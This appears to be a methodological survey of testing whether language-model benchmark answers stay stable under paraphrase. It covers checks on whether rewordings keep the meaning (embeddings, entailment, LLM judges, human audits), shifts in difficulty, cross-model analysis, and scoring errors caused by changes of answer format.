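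Comparing embeddings catches rewordings that have drifted off the subject, but a small change of wording can alter the task and barely move the vector. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write about 2,000 rewordings of robot instructions, then filtered them with an LLM judge and a minimum similarity of 0.55. Of the 118 rejected rewordings, the judge caught 115 and the similarity threshold caught three. One rewording that the judge rejected had replaced careful placement with "drop", yet its similarity to the original was 0.93.

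Raising the similarity floor would not have solved this. Rewordings that only swapped in synonyms had an average similarity of 0.95, against 0.86 for those with a new sentence structure and 0.81 for conversational ones. A floor of 0.9 would still keep the "drop" instruction but reject many legitimate conversational requests, leaving only variants close to the original. Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) also found in *SPARTA* that one dimension of the embedding model SONAR tracks sentence length almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.96), so two sentences with the same meaning may score as less similar just because one is longer.

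*Entailment* is closer to what the evaluator wants to measure. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two statements that entail each other are equivalent. Models trained to detect entailment can check each direction separately, which helps to diagnose a faulty variant. If the variant entails the original but the original doesn't entail the variant, the variant has added something. For example, changing "got a discount" to "saved 10% with a coupon" adds the amount and the coupon. If only the original entails the variant, the variant has lost something.

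Questions are not true or false, so the evaluator first has to turn them into statements, for example by putting the same answer into both. This step can hide faults in the rewording. Any model that uses the fact that Warsaw is in Poland will classify "Marie Curie was born in the Polish city of Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" as equivalent.

Srikanth and colleagues tried entailment models as an automatic filter and found them too strict for the label-preserving standard, as the coupon example suggests. Machine-written paraphrases were also 3–4% more likely than human ones to pass the entailment test in both directions. Such a filter would therefore slightly over-represent machine-written variants in a mixed set, and these were easier in most of their tests.

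### Language models as judges

An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the original and the variant and classifies them as equivalent or not. It can detect and identify errors such as a reversed condition or a change from placing to dropping. But it can also accept variants that are clearly not equivalent.

Zinkovich and colleagues found this while testing models that outline the part of an image described in a text query. They collected rewordings from several methods, including attack programs that search for wordings on which the model fails. LLM judges accepted some that read like riddles. One replaced "the sauce" with a component that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish, spread over the plate in "a somewhat fluid form", which could equally describe oil or dressing. Another replaced "the youngest person" with the individual who would be "closest to the beginning" if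 everyone lined up in order of birth. Zinkovich and colleagues present this as an example of indirect, wordy language, but it also reverses the meaning, because the first person in order of birth is the oldest.

The judge probably makes these mistakes because it sees the original beside the riddle and so already has the solution. An evaluator could guard against this by having another model restate the variant's question in plain words without seeing the original, and then having the judge compare that restatement with the original.

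It also helps to use different models to write and judge the rewordings. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to write and Claude Sonnet 5 to judge, whereas Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both. A model that checks its own rewording will probably interpret it as intended. In InfiniteScienceGym, two of the three rewording models gave answers most consistent with their template answers when the rewordings were their own, and Bentham and Srikumar suggest that models are better at resolving ambiguities they introduced themselves. Two models from the same developer may still miss the same errors.

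### Human readers

Evaluators assess the other checks by comparing them with human readers, who often disagree with the judge. One member of Li and colleagues' team read all 240 rewordings used in their tests, which had all passed the judge, and decided that 78 of them (32%) changed the task.

That figure rests on the judgment of one person, who knew the study's hypotheses and recorded no reasons. It may also overstate the fault rate among all the variants the judge accepted, because Li and colleagues picked the final variants to be as different from one another as possible, and unusual wordings are probably faulty more often. Some cases are also debatable. One rewording of "pick up the black bowl … and place it on the plate" states that the bowl's "new spot is on the plate". Most people would read this as a request, but a strict reader could object that it contains no instruction. Still,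 the judge accepted about 94% of candidates despite a strict prompt with explicit criteria, so its approval is weak evidence that a variant is valid.

Someone who has just read the original can fill in a condition missing from the variant without noticing. It is better to have people answer the variant before they see the original or the official answer. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *VeRA*, a system in which a language model writes programs that generate new maths problems and calculate their answers. Six auditors with science or engineering PhDs solved the problems without seeing the code. When they disagreed with the program, a senior auditor decided, and the team rejected any case that remained unresolved. One kind of fault they found, which running the program could not have revealed, was a question with two possible readings where the program had calculated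 the answer to only one.

### When to reject a variant

A judge or a reader needs more specific guidance than "same meaning". Most of the grounds in this table come from the judge prompt that Li and colleagues used. The last two are additions for factual questions.

| Ground for rejection | Original | Faulty rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a constraint | Using a chi-square test, is there a relationship? | Is there a significant relationship? |
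| Adds a constraint | Put the bowl on the plate | Gently put the bowl on the plate |
| Changes an object, attribute, quantity or relation | At most 269.3 seconds | More than 269.3 seconds |
| Introduces an ambiguity | The sauce | The fluid part of the dish |
| Resolves an ambiguity | Pick up the bowl (two are in view) | Pick up the black bowl |
| Changes the goal | Place it on the plate | Slide it toward the plate |
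| Is not a rewording | Any question | The same text, or an unrelated question |
| Changes how precise the answer must be | In which city was Marie Curie born? | Where was Marie Curie born? |
| Gives a hint | In which city was Marie Curie born? | In which Polish city was Marie Curie born? |

If a variant resolves an ambiguity in the original question, a model may fail the original and pass the variant for a reason unrelated to stability. Generators often make this kind of change, and it can look like an improvement. A variant can also introduce ambiguity, as when "Where was Marie Curie born?" makes "Poland" a correct reply that the answer key doesn't contain.

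A rewording can differ from the original in word choice, sentence structure, clause order and politeness, and it can contain typos if the test is about typos. An evaluator who uses the label-preserving standard can also allow small added details that fit the scene and don't hint at the answer.

### False acceptances and false rejections

A check can accept an invalid variant (a *false acceptance*) or reject a valid one (a *false rejection*). A stricter check usually produces fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

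Zinkovich and colleagues measured both on 310 pairs that they had labelled by hand. They report precision, the share of accepted pairs that were valid, and recall, the share of valid pairs that the judge accepted. These imply 111 valid and 199 invalid pairs, and the following errors:

| Check | Invalid pairs accepted | Valid pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, simple prompt | 116 (58%) | 4 (4%) |
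| Qwen3-32B, best prompt | 93 (47%) | 6 (5%) |
| Qwen3-32B, best prompt, plus rules and a similarity floor | 46 (23%) | 17 (15%) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, simple prompt, plus rules and a similarity floor | 17 (9%) | 44 (40%) |

The best prompt included ten worked examples and a scale from 1 to 5, and a pair passed only if it scored 5. Adding the filters to it removed 47 false acceptances but caused 11 more false rejections, which is an improvement for most purposes.

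These numbers may not carry over fully to another test, for two reasons. Zinkovich and colleagues counted any change of capitalisation or final punctuation as invalid, so some of the pairs they rejected would count as valid in an ordinary stability test. They also chose the similarity floor of 0.825 using the same 310 pairs, which makes the filtered results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

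VeRA gives an example of setting a threshold, although its judge checks the answers to newly generated problems, not paraphrases. For each harder problem the system generates, the judge sees five proposed answers in random order and marks each as correct or incorrect. Two are copies of the program's answer, and three are slightly wrong versions of it. A judge that approves everything gets two of the five right, and one that rejects everything gets three, so neither would pass a problem when the threshold is four.

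Cheng and colleagues compared two thresholds on 50 problems with human judgements:

| Judge's verdicts that must be right | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five | 1 | 3 |
| All five | 0 | 14 |

The stricter threshold would have avoided one bad problem by discarding 11 more good ones. It is better only if accepting a bad problem does more than 11 times as much harm as losing a good one. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of four of five, which was reasonable because human auditors would check the accepted problems. But the sample contained only one false acceptance, so the benefit of the stricter threshold is very uncertain.

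For paraphrases, a strict judge is often better, because replacing a rejected variant costs almost nothing. Li and colleagues spent $7.25 in total on writing and judging the roughly 2,000 robot instructions. But false rejections are not random. If a judge tends to reject unusual but valid wordings, the remaining variants will be too conventional, and generating more of them will not help. An evaluator can check for this by comparing acceptance rates across kinds of rewording and reading some of the rejected variants.

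A better check can reduce both errors at once. In another experiment on maths answers, Cheng and colleagues compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate among five copies of the model, each with different instructions. Averaged over three runs on 195 proposed answers, false acceptances fell from 24.7 to 3.0 with the debate, and false rejections from 27.7 to 21.0. The debate could take up to 25 model calls per answer. Nobody has shown that debate brings the same gain when checking paraphrases, but testing this would be straightforward.

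### What an audit can establish

In an audit, people read a random sample of the variants and estimate what share of the whole set is valid. Since the sample is small, the estimate needs an interval. The *Wilson interval* is a good choice here, because the simpler textbook formula behaves badly when the share is close to 100%. If p̂ is the share valid in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

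[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

GPT-OSS's rewordings in InfiniteScienceGym had 48 valid out of 50. Putting in p̂ = 0.96 and n = 50 gives (0.998 ± 0.067) / 1.077, or about 87% to 99%. The true share of faulty variants could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. (The textbook formula would have put the upper limit at 101%.)

The same calculation gives 48–74% for Gemma and 65–87% for Qwen3. GPT-OSS was clearly the best of the three, but 50 questions per model are too few to show that Qwen3 was better than Gemma.

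Larger audits narrow the interval slowly:

| Variants audited | Valid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 87–99% |
| 100 | 96 | 90–98% |
| 200 | 192 | 92–98% |
| 500 | 480 | 94–97% |

A set of variants can contain faulty ones even when a checked sample has none. If the true fault rate is q, the chance of seeing no faults in n independent variants is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the fault rate. To show that fewer than 5% of variants are faulty, an evaluator needs to check at least 59 and find no faults. Showing that fewer than 1% are faulty requires at least 299.

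Auditors accepted all 209 new versions of competition problems that Cheng and colleagues generated without deliberately making them harder, which puts an upper limit of 1.4% on the rate of faulty versions if errors are independent. But the 209 versions came from only 149 programs, and a mistake in one program could spoil every version it produced. Counting each program once raises the limit to 2.0%. Variants from the same template or list can also share errors, so reviewers who can read only a fixed number of variants usually learn more from one variant of each of many items than from several variants of each of a few.

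### Running the audit

The sample should come from the variants that will actually go into the test, after all the automatic filters have run. A simple random sample is enough to estimate the overall share of valid variants. If the evaluator also wants to know about particular generators or kinds of rewording, they can sample each group separately and then weight the results by group size:

share valid = Σ W_g · p_g,

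where W_g is group g's share of the whole set and p_g is the share valid in its sample. Without the weights, a group that the evaluator deliberately over-sampled would distort the total.

The readers should not know which model wrote a variant, what kind of change it was meant to make, what the judge decided or, most importantly, whether the tested model answered it correctly. Readers who know that the tested model failed on a wording will look harder for faults in that wording, and will then excuse the model's real mistakes. Li and colleagues hid the kind of change and shuffled the order. Including a few variants with deliberate faults will show whether the readers are paying attention.

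At least two people should independently read some of the same variants, so that the evaluator can report how often they agree. The Wilson interval accounts only for sampling error, not for readers who miss faults or apply different standards.

An audit of accepted variants gives only half of the judge's errors. To measure the rest, readers must also check a sample of the variants that the judge rejected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 1,880 of 2,000 candidates and rejects 120. Readers check 100 from each group, and find 10 invalid variants among the accepted and 20 valid ones among the rejected. Scaling up gives:

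| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,692 | 24 |
| Invalid | 188 | 96 |

The judge's false rejection rate is 24 / (1,692 + 24), or 1.4%. Its false acceptance rate is 188 / (188 + 96), or 66%. Although the judge accepted two-thirds of the faulty variants, 90% of the accepted set is valid, mostly because the generator wrote few faulty variants.

For the same reason, precision figures do not carry over from one set of variants to another. If π is the share of candidates that are valid, a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate, then

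precision = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)a].

With the simple prompt, Qwen3-32B accepted 58% of the invalid SPARTA pairs (a = 0.58) and rejected 4% of the valid ones (r = 0.04). Only 36% of the pairs were valid, because many came from attack programs and Zinkovich and colleagues deliberately included 60 very long ones. As a result, the model's precision was 48%. On candidates that were 95% valid, the same error rates would give a precision of 97%. The error rates may also change, since a judge that makes mistakes on riddles may do better or worse on variants that drop a condition. It is safest to measure them on a sample of the variants the judge will check.

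## Checking that a rewording is no harder than the original

A variant can keep the meaning exactly and still be harder to answer. Each of these asks for the same city as "In which city was Marie Curie born?":

| Change | Variant |
|---|---|
| Rarer words | Which municipality witnessed Marie Curie's nativity? |
| Greater length | Of all the cities in the world, and there are a great many of them, which is the one in which Marie Curie was born? |
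| Tangled syntax | The city that the woman the world knows as Marie Curie was born in is which? |
| Lost cue | In which city did Marie Curie come into the world? |
| Noise | In ,which !city was (Marie. Curie ]born?- |

The lost cue is the word "born", which most accounts of her life put close to "Warsaw".

A *difficulty shift* is a change of wording that keeps the meaning but makes an item harder or easier for any competent reader. Vocabulary is a common cause. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (2026), three experts compared pairs of reading questions and cited the passage's vocabulary in about half their explanations. Length is a more doubtful cause. *KAQG* (2025), a system that generates exam questions, scores longer questions as harder but does not test this assumption.

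Making a question harder to read changes the explanation for a wrong answer. If a model fails on a rewording that uses "nativity", the evaluator will record the failure as fragility, though many people would stumble on the word too. If real users write like that, the rewording should count toward θ, but the lower θ then partly reflects how hard the questions are to read.

Noise is the clearest example of a rewording that can keep a question's meaning but make it harder. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, tested eleven models on questions with extra spaces, random capitals and stray punctuation. At their heaviest punctuation setting, a question about the richest person who didn't finish high school begins "(,Who(, .is the !richest [person". They required their other rewordings to pass a similarity check, but treated noise as meaning-preserving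 "by construction". That is defensible because a patient reader can recover the question, but the question may still be harder than before. Random capitals probably make almost no difference to a reader, while twenty misplaced punctuation marks probably cause some mistakes.

Omar and colleagues measured how much each reply differed from the model's reply to the clean question, not whether it was correct, so their scores don't show how far noise lowers θ. In their length variants, difficulty and meaning can change together. The shortest version of the same question, "Richest high school dropout?", drops "in the world" and arguably excludes anyone who never started high school.

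### Cloned exam questions

Exam boards have faced this problem for decades, because they need many versions of a question to stop answers leaking. They distinguish *radicals*, features that affect a question's difficulty, from *incidentals*, features that don't. In an addition problem, the size of the numbers is a radical, and whether the pupil is adding apples or pears should be an incidental. When researchers test whether a model's answer survives rewording, they assume that wording is an incidental.

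Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, tested whether different versions of an exam question were equally hard for 2,218 final-year medical students at 12 UK schools. They used software to make four versions of each of 50 questions, changing details such as the patient's age or the description of the pain. After they removed four questions with problems, the share of correct answers differed between versions by at least 15 percentage points for 21 of the remaining 46.

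The largest differences seemed to come from lost cues. On a question about kidney stones, the share of correct answers ranged from 30% to 60%, and students did better when the text used the textbook phrase "loin to groin" for the path of the pain. On a question about lung disease, more students chose a scan for cancer when the text mentioned a weight loss of 2 kg. These variants changed clinical details, so they are likely to affect difficulty more than a pure paraphrase would.

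Westacott and colleagues assigned each test paper to whole schools, so some of the differences in scores may be due to differences between schools. Average scores on the four papers ranged from 55% to 65%. School differences could explain a gap of 15 points on one question, but a gap of 30 is hard to explain that way.

Experts did not anticipate these differences. Panels of examiners estimated how likely a barely passing student was to get each version right. Their estimates varied by an average of only 3 points across the four versions of a question, while students' actual results varied by 10. Experts can reach the diagnosis from any of the descriptions, so they don't notice which one a novice needs. Colleagues asked whether a variant "looks harder" are likely to miss the same differences. An LLM judge is no better unless its judgments are checked against actual answers. In *The Architect,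 the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), an automatic evaluator passed 99.4% of multiple-choice questions that the generator had tried to make easy and 99.1% of those it had tried to make hard. The paper notes that these rates don't show whether the "hard" questions are harder for students.

Other studies of cloned questions give a more mixed picture. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, generated 612 picture-based maths questions from 48 templates and gave them to schoolchildren in Luxembourg. They expected the setting of a problem to be an incidental. For number problems, it changed the difficulty in six of seven templates in Grade 1 and seven of eight in Grade 3, but only two of eight in Grade 5. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation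 on difficulty*, analysed more than 300 question generators in university science and engineering courses, and in most cases found no significant effect of the details that the software varied. (No significant effect is not proof of equal difficulty, particularly where few students saw each version.)

Surface changes therefore often leave difficulty alone, but not reliably enough to assume it. The evaluator has to collect answers.

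### Comparing variants across models

The practical test is to give the same variants to many models. If nearly all of them do worse on a wording, the wording is probably the cause. Either it is harder than the original, or it is a *defective variant*, one whose meaning or correct answer has changed or become ambiguous. A drop in only one model is probably due to that model.

Suppose four imaginary models each answer three wordings of the Marie Curie question 20 times, with random sampling switched on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a second number in brackets:

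| Model | Original | "Name the city where Marie Curie was born" | Punctuation noise | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 (−5) | 95 (+10) | 65 (−5) | 85 |
| B | 90 (−5) | 90 (+10) | 60 (−5) | 80 |
| C | 85 (−5) | 85 (+10) | 55 (−5) | 75 |
| D | 90 (+15) | 30 (−30) | 60 (+15) | 60 |
| Column mean | 90 | 75 | 60 | 75 |

The row means show which models are better overall, and the column means show which wordings are easier. These are the *main effects*. The number in brackets is the *interaction*, the part of a result that the main effects don't explain:

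interaction = cell − row mean − column mean + overall mean.

For Model D on "Name the city", that is 30 − 60 − 75 + 75 = −30, by far the furthest from zero in the table, so Model D is fragile on this wording. The noisy version has no comparable outlier, because all four models lost 30 points on it.

The column means are slightly misleading here. The mean for "Name the city" is 15 points below the original because Model D failed on it, although the other three models scored no lower than on the original. The median drop from the original avoids this problem, and is 0 points for "Name the city" and 30 for the noise.

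Percentages also behave badly near 100%, where a good model has little room to show that one wording is easier than another. The usual remedy in exam statistics is to work with log-odds. If p is the chance that model m answers variant v correctly, then

log[p / (1 − p)] = a_m − d_v + g_mv,

where a_m is the model's ability, d_v is the variant's difficulty and g_mv is the interaction. The difficulty shift is d_v minus the difficulty of the original wording. Exam boards use the same idea to find questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group of pupils. Sonnleitner and colleagues applied it to features of questions and found some that worked differently for children from different cultural backgrounds, whatever language they spoke at home.

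In a deterministic test, each model gives a single right or wrong answer to each variant, so the evaluator can't tell a real interaction between model and wording from an isolated slip on one item. To separate the two, the evaluator can pool results for the same kind of change, such as passive voice, across many items. A failure shared by many models is informative even for a single variant. If ten models each failed a variant independently 10% of the time, the chance of eight or more failing together would be less than one in a million.

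The test alone can't separate harder variants from defective ones, but it helps to check which models fail and whether they give the same wrong answer. A harder variant should lower weak models' accuracy more than strong models', and the wrong answers should vary. On a defective variant, strong models should fail too, often with the same "wrong" answer, because that answer is correct for the question as reworded. Someone should then read the variants that most models failed, and some of the others, since some defects may not show up in the scores. Westacott and colleagues removed one question because some versions had more than one correct answer, which they discovered only by reading them.

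### When all the models share a weakness

A wording that every model fails may still be easy for people, because models can share weaknesses. Most language models learn from similar web text, and some learn from each other's output. They also read text in chunks of several letters, and stray punctuation inside a word breaks up the chunks they are used to. In such cases the wording's main effect reflects a weakness the models share, and calling it a difficulty shift would excuse a real fault.

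Memorisation has a similar effect. If a popular benchmark was in every model's training data, all the models may do unusually well on the original wording and worse on every variant. The variants would look harder only because the original had become too easy. Comparing the variants with one another, as well as with the original, would reveal this, because memorisation should make scores drop by about the same amount on every variant, while differences in difficulty should make the drop vary.

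The best way to check whether a rewording is harder than the original is to have people answer the two wordings, not rate them. Each person should see only one wording of an item, chosen at random. An evaluator needs about 250 answers per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75% correct. That is too many to collect for every variant of every item, but it is manageable if answers are pooled across many items for each kind of change, or if only a short list of variants that all the models failed is tested.

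### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They wrote each variant using a randomly chosen hint about either structure, such as reordering the clauses, or tone, such as casual, polite or confident. They limited shared words, used an LLM judge, and filtered the variants with an entailment model. Five annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs of questions.

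The *mismatch rate* in this table is the share of questions on which a model's grade for the original wording differs from its most common grade across the variants:

| Benchmark | Questions | Annotators agreed with filters | Mean change in average accuracy, in points | Highest mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 511 | 98.0% | −0.6 | 23.1% |
| SimpleQA | 1,129 | 96.9% | −0.7 | 21.8% |
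| MATH-500 | 152 | 94.6% | −2.9 | 23.3% |
| GSM8K | 989 | 92.4% | −5.2 | 17.7% |

As in Tran's word-swap tests, accuracy changed little even though many individual answers changed. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original questions as by majority vote over the variants, but its grade changed on 23.1% of the questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by 0.1 points, but its grade changed on 13.9% of the questions. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but their grades still changed on some questions.

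For the factual benchmarks, this is good evidence that the models are sensitive to the wording itself. Harder variants would mostly lower grades, but on TruthfulQA the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and five of the 13 models had higher average accuracy on the variants. The annotators also found few faults there.

Faghih and colleagues also tried to improve seven models' answers to SimpleQA questions by having each model paraphrase the question before answering it. Six gave more correct answers, but partly because most of them declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

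### Why did every model do worse on GSM8K?

GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, looks different. Average accuracy fell for all 13 models, by between 3.3 and 6.4 points. Majority-vote accuracy, which counts a question as correct if the model's most common answer across the variants is correct, moved much less:

| Model | Original | Average over variants | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7 | 58.3 (−4.4) | 60.3 (−2.3) |
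| Llama-3 8B | 77.8 | 71.4 (−6.4) | 74.5 (−3.3) |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6 | 77.3 (−3.3) | 82.1 (+1.5) |
| Qwen-3 4B | 90.8 | 85.6 (−5.2) | 90.7 (−0.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 (−4.3) | 93.6 (−0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.9 | 89.6 (−5.3) | 93.5 (−1.4) |

The extra errors could arise because the models are fragile, the variants are harder, or a few of the variants are defective. If the models had failed on whole sets of variants, the majority vote would have fallen as far as the average, so the extra errors mostly fell on a minority of each question's variants. This does little to settle which explanation is right, because a few awkward wordings per question would produce the same pattern under all three.

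The drops in accuracy across models are better explained by a small share of very bad variants than by all the variants being slightly harder. If every variant were harder by the amount on the log-odds scale that takes Qwen-3 0.6B from 62.7% to 58.3%, GPT-4.1-mini would fall from 94.9% to only about 93.9%. It actually fell to 89.6%. If instead 6% of the variants were so garbled that no model could give the expected answer, GPT-4.1-mini would fall to 89.2% and Qwen-3 0.6B to 58.9%, both close to the real results. A small number of variants that were extremely hard for every model would fit equally well.

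Other evidence supports this. The annotators disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, the highest rate of the four benchmarks, and accuracy fell more on benchmarks where they disagreed more. SimpleQA is weak evidence for this trend because most of the models got almost nothing right on it, so their accuracy could not fall much. Word problems contain several numbers and conditions, so a rewording has more chances to lose one. Models that reasoned at length, which should cope best with awkward phrasing, still lost between 4.3 and 5.6 points.

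Fragility must also explain some of the loss. If the only cause were that 6% of variants were garbled, GPT-3.5 would have lost about 4.8 points and Llama-3 8B about 4.7. They lost 3.3 and 6.4, so the models did not all respond to the variants in the same way.

Faghih and colleagues tested whether loose paraphrases caused their results by keeping a GSM8K variant only if a second judge also accepted it. With GPT-5 as the second judge, agreement with the human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%, and the average number of variants per question fell from 8.4 to 7.3. The mismatch rates of weaker models hardly changed. GPT-3.5's, for example, went from 12.7% to 12.8%. This supports their claim that loose paraphrases were not the cause and that weaker models really are unstable.

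The stricter check made a larger difference for the strongest models. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. These rates represent small numbers of questions, but the drops suggest that questionable variants caused a third to a half of these two models' apparent instability.

The check also does not explain the fall in average accuracy. Mismatch rates depend on the majority vote, which one or two defective variants out of eight will rarely change. Those variants would lower average accuracy directly, but the comparison of stricter filters lists only majority-vote accuracy and mismatch rates. If defective variants caused most of the fall, the five-point gap should shrink to one or two points when the second judge removes them, whereas it should stay near five if the models are fragile.

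Results for each variant would show whether the fall in scores came mainly from problems with the variants or from fragility in the models. GSM8K had about 8,300 variants, and eight of the 13 models scored above 90% on the original questions. If the later errors come from separate weaknesses, then on questions that all eight models got right in the original wording, they should almost never all fail on the same variant. If 5% of the variants are defective, the eight should fail together on several hundred, often with the same wrong number. Someone could read those variants in a day or two. Until then, the most likely explanation is that defective or extremely hard variants caused most of the fall, and that some real fragility, mainly in the weaker models, added to it.

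Two tables of GSM8K results give different figures for strict accuracy, the share of questions on which a model gets every variant right. For GPT-4.1, one table gives 70.0% and the other 87.2%. Only the lower figure is consistent with how often the model's answers to two variants of the same question disagreed.

### Lower scores with the same ranking

The same question applies to a much larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, along with five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. Six of the 34 scored below chance on the original MMLU questions, so their scores had little room to fall. The drop may therefore have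 affected nearly every model that could do the task at all.

The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. At 0.9, about 95% of pairs of models stay in the same order. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are useful for comparing models but overestimate how well those models cope with ordinary variation in language.

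The conclusion about rankings is sound for models this far apart, with average scores from 24% to 87%, but it provides little evidence about two close competitors. The conclusion about robustness is less secure, because a harder test could also lower the scores while keeping the models in the same order. The study assumes that paraphrasing left the difficulty unchanged, and its main evidence is that models averaged 54% on both the first and last paraphrases. This shows that the two were about equally hard, but not that either was as easy as the original.

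The paraphraser's instructions give a reason for doubt. It was told to avoid negations, which is awkward for a question that asks which option is *not* true, and to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, which supplied about 15,000 of the questions, a model must choose the best continuation of a passage. If the passage stops mid-sentence and the paraphraser finishes the sentence, the correct option may no longer fit.

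Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks of the paraphrases to future work, but they released all the paraphrases and every model's answers. Anyone can therefore build the model-by-variant table for about 265,000 variants and start by reading those that the best models all got wrong.

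## Scoring the answers without mistaking format changes for errors

Rewording a question can change the form of a model's answer without changing its content. Suppose the Marie Curie item is multiple choice, with Warsaw as option B, and an imaginary model gives five different replies to five variants. The table shows which replies two simple scoring programs would accept:

| Reply | Really correct? | Accepted if the first character is "B" | Accepted if the reply contains "Warsaw" |
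|---|---|---|---|
| B | yes | yes | no |
| Warsaw | yes | no | yes |
| The answer is B. | yes | no | no |
| Warszawa | yes | no | no |
| Not Warsaw but Paris | no | no | yes |

A correct answer can lose marks because its number format differs from the answer key's. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common score for short answers that counts matching words. This score gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the answer key has "50 years".

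Let m be the share of correct answers that a scorer marks wrong, and f the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. An item's stability probability then appears as

observed θ = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f.

If a scorer rejects 10% of correct answers (m = 0.1) and accepts no wrong ones (f = 0), a model that is right on every variant appears to be right on only 90% of them (θ = 0.9). Accepting wrong answers raises the score and can hide instability. When a model's true accuracy on two kinds of wording differs by D, the observed difference is D(1 − m − f) if m and f are the same for both. If they aren't, the scores can differ even when the true accuracies are equal.

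### Comparing the probabilities of the options

Many multiple-choice tests determine the model's answer from probabilities rather than a written reply. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the answer. The usual score is the option's *log-likelihood*, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its successive pieces of text. This method takes little compute, is repeatable, and leaves no reply to misread.

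However, it rewards familiar wording. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English text and another on the same text after translation into Spanish and back. Both texts should contain much the same facts, but the first model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag.

Their remedy, ParaEval, gives every option up to six phrasings and scores it by the most probable one:

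score of an option = max log P(phrasing | question), over all its phrasings.

This cut the gap on ARC-Easy to 0.1 points. On HellaSwag it put the second model about 1.3 points ahead.

Janeiro and colleagues also tried rewording only some of the options. Using the best phrasing for only the correct option raised accuracy by about 8–14%, depending on model size, and doing the same for only the wrong options lowered it by about 12–13%. Part of this effect comes from the selection itself, because the best of several phrasings will usually beat a single one. The gaps between the matched models are better evidence that wording matters, because every option gets the same treatment in that comparison.

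ParaEval is designed to measure whether a model can recall a fact under at least one phrasing. Taking the maximum score across phrasings discards the variation that a stability test measures, so an evaluator who wants to estimate θ needs to keep a separate result for each phrasing.

The choice of scoring method can matter more than the differences between models. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that scores from log-likelihoods and two other methods could differ by over ten points on the same benchmark, according to Janeiro and colleagues' summary.

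### Searching the reply for a pattern

Programs that score written replies often use *regular expressions*, which are search patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. They fail when a model formats its answer in an unexpected way. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, compares such a program with LLM judges and a human reader. Every prompt asked for the words "the answer is X". Each row of this selection gives the percentage of the same 100 replies marked correct:

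| Benchmark | Model | Pattern | LLM judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79 | 84 | 85 |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 57 | 92 | 92 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-3-27B | 82 | 93 | 93 |

The pattern missed more than a third of Llama's correct answers on GSM8K. Bold, italic and boxed text are typical causes of such misses. On MMLU, Gemma followed the requested format more closely than Qwen, which is largely why the pattern put Gemma a point ahead when it was really five points behind.

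Some scoring programs guess when their patterns find no answer. *ABCD* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice evaluation, describes the standard scorer for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. If the scorer's earlier patterns find nothing, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, which could be the pronoun "I". *ABCD*'s own first pattern worked on more than 95% of replies for most models but only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, so a fallback like this affects some models far more than others.

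Scoring errors are greatest when a variant changes the requested format and the scorer stays the same. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, scored five small models on ARC-Challenge by the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 80% over four prompt variants but 14% on a fifth, with an instruction to reason before answering. Guessing would have scored 25%. Replies to the fifth variant often began with words such as "The" or "Let", which the scorer marked wrong regardless of the answer that followed.

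Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same replies in two ways. Searching for phrases such as "Final answer" recovered 94% of the loss. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and letting the model write only a letter from A to D recovered slightly more than the full loss.

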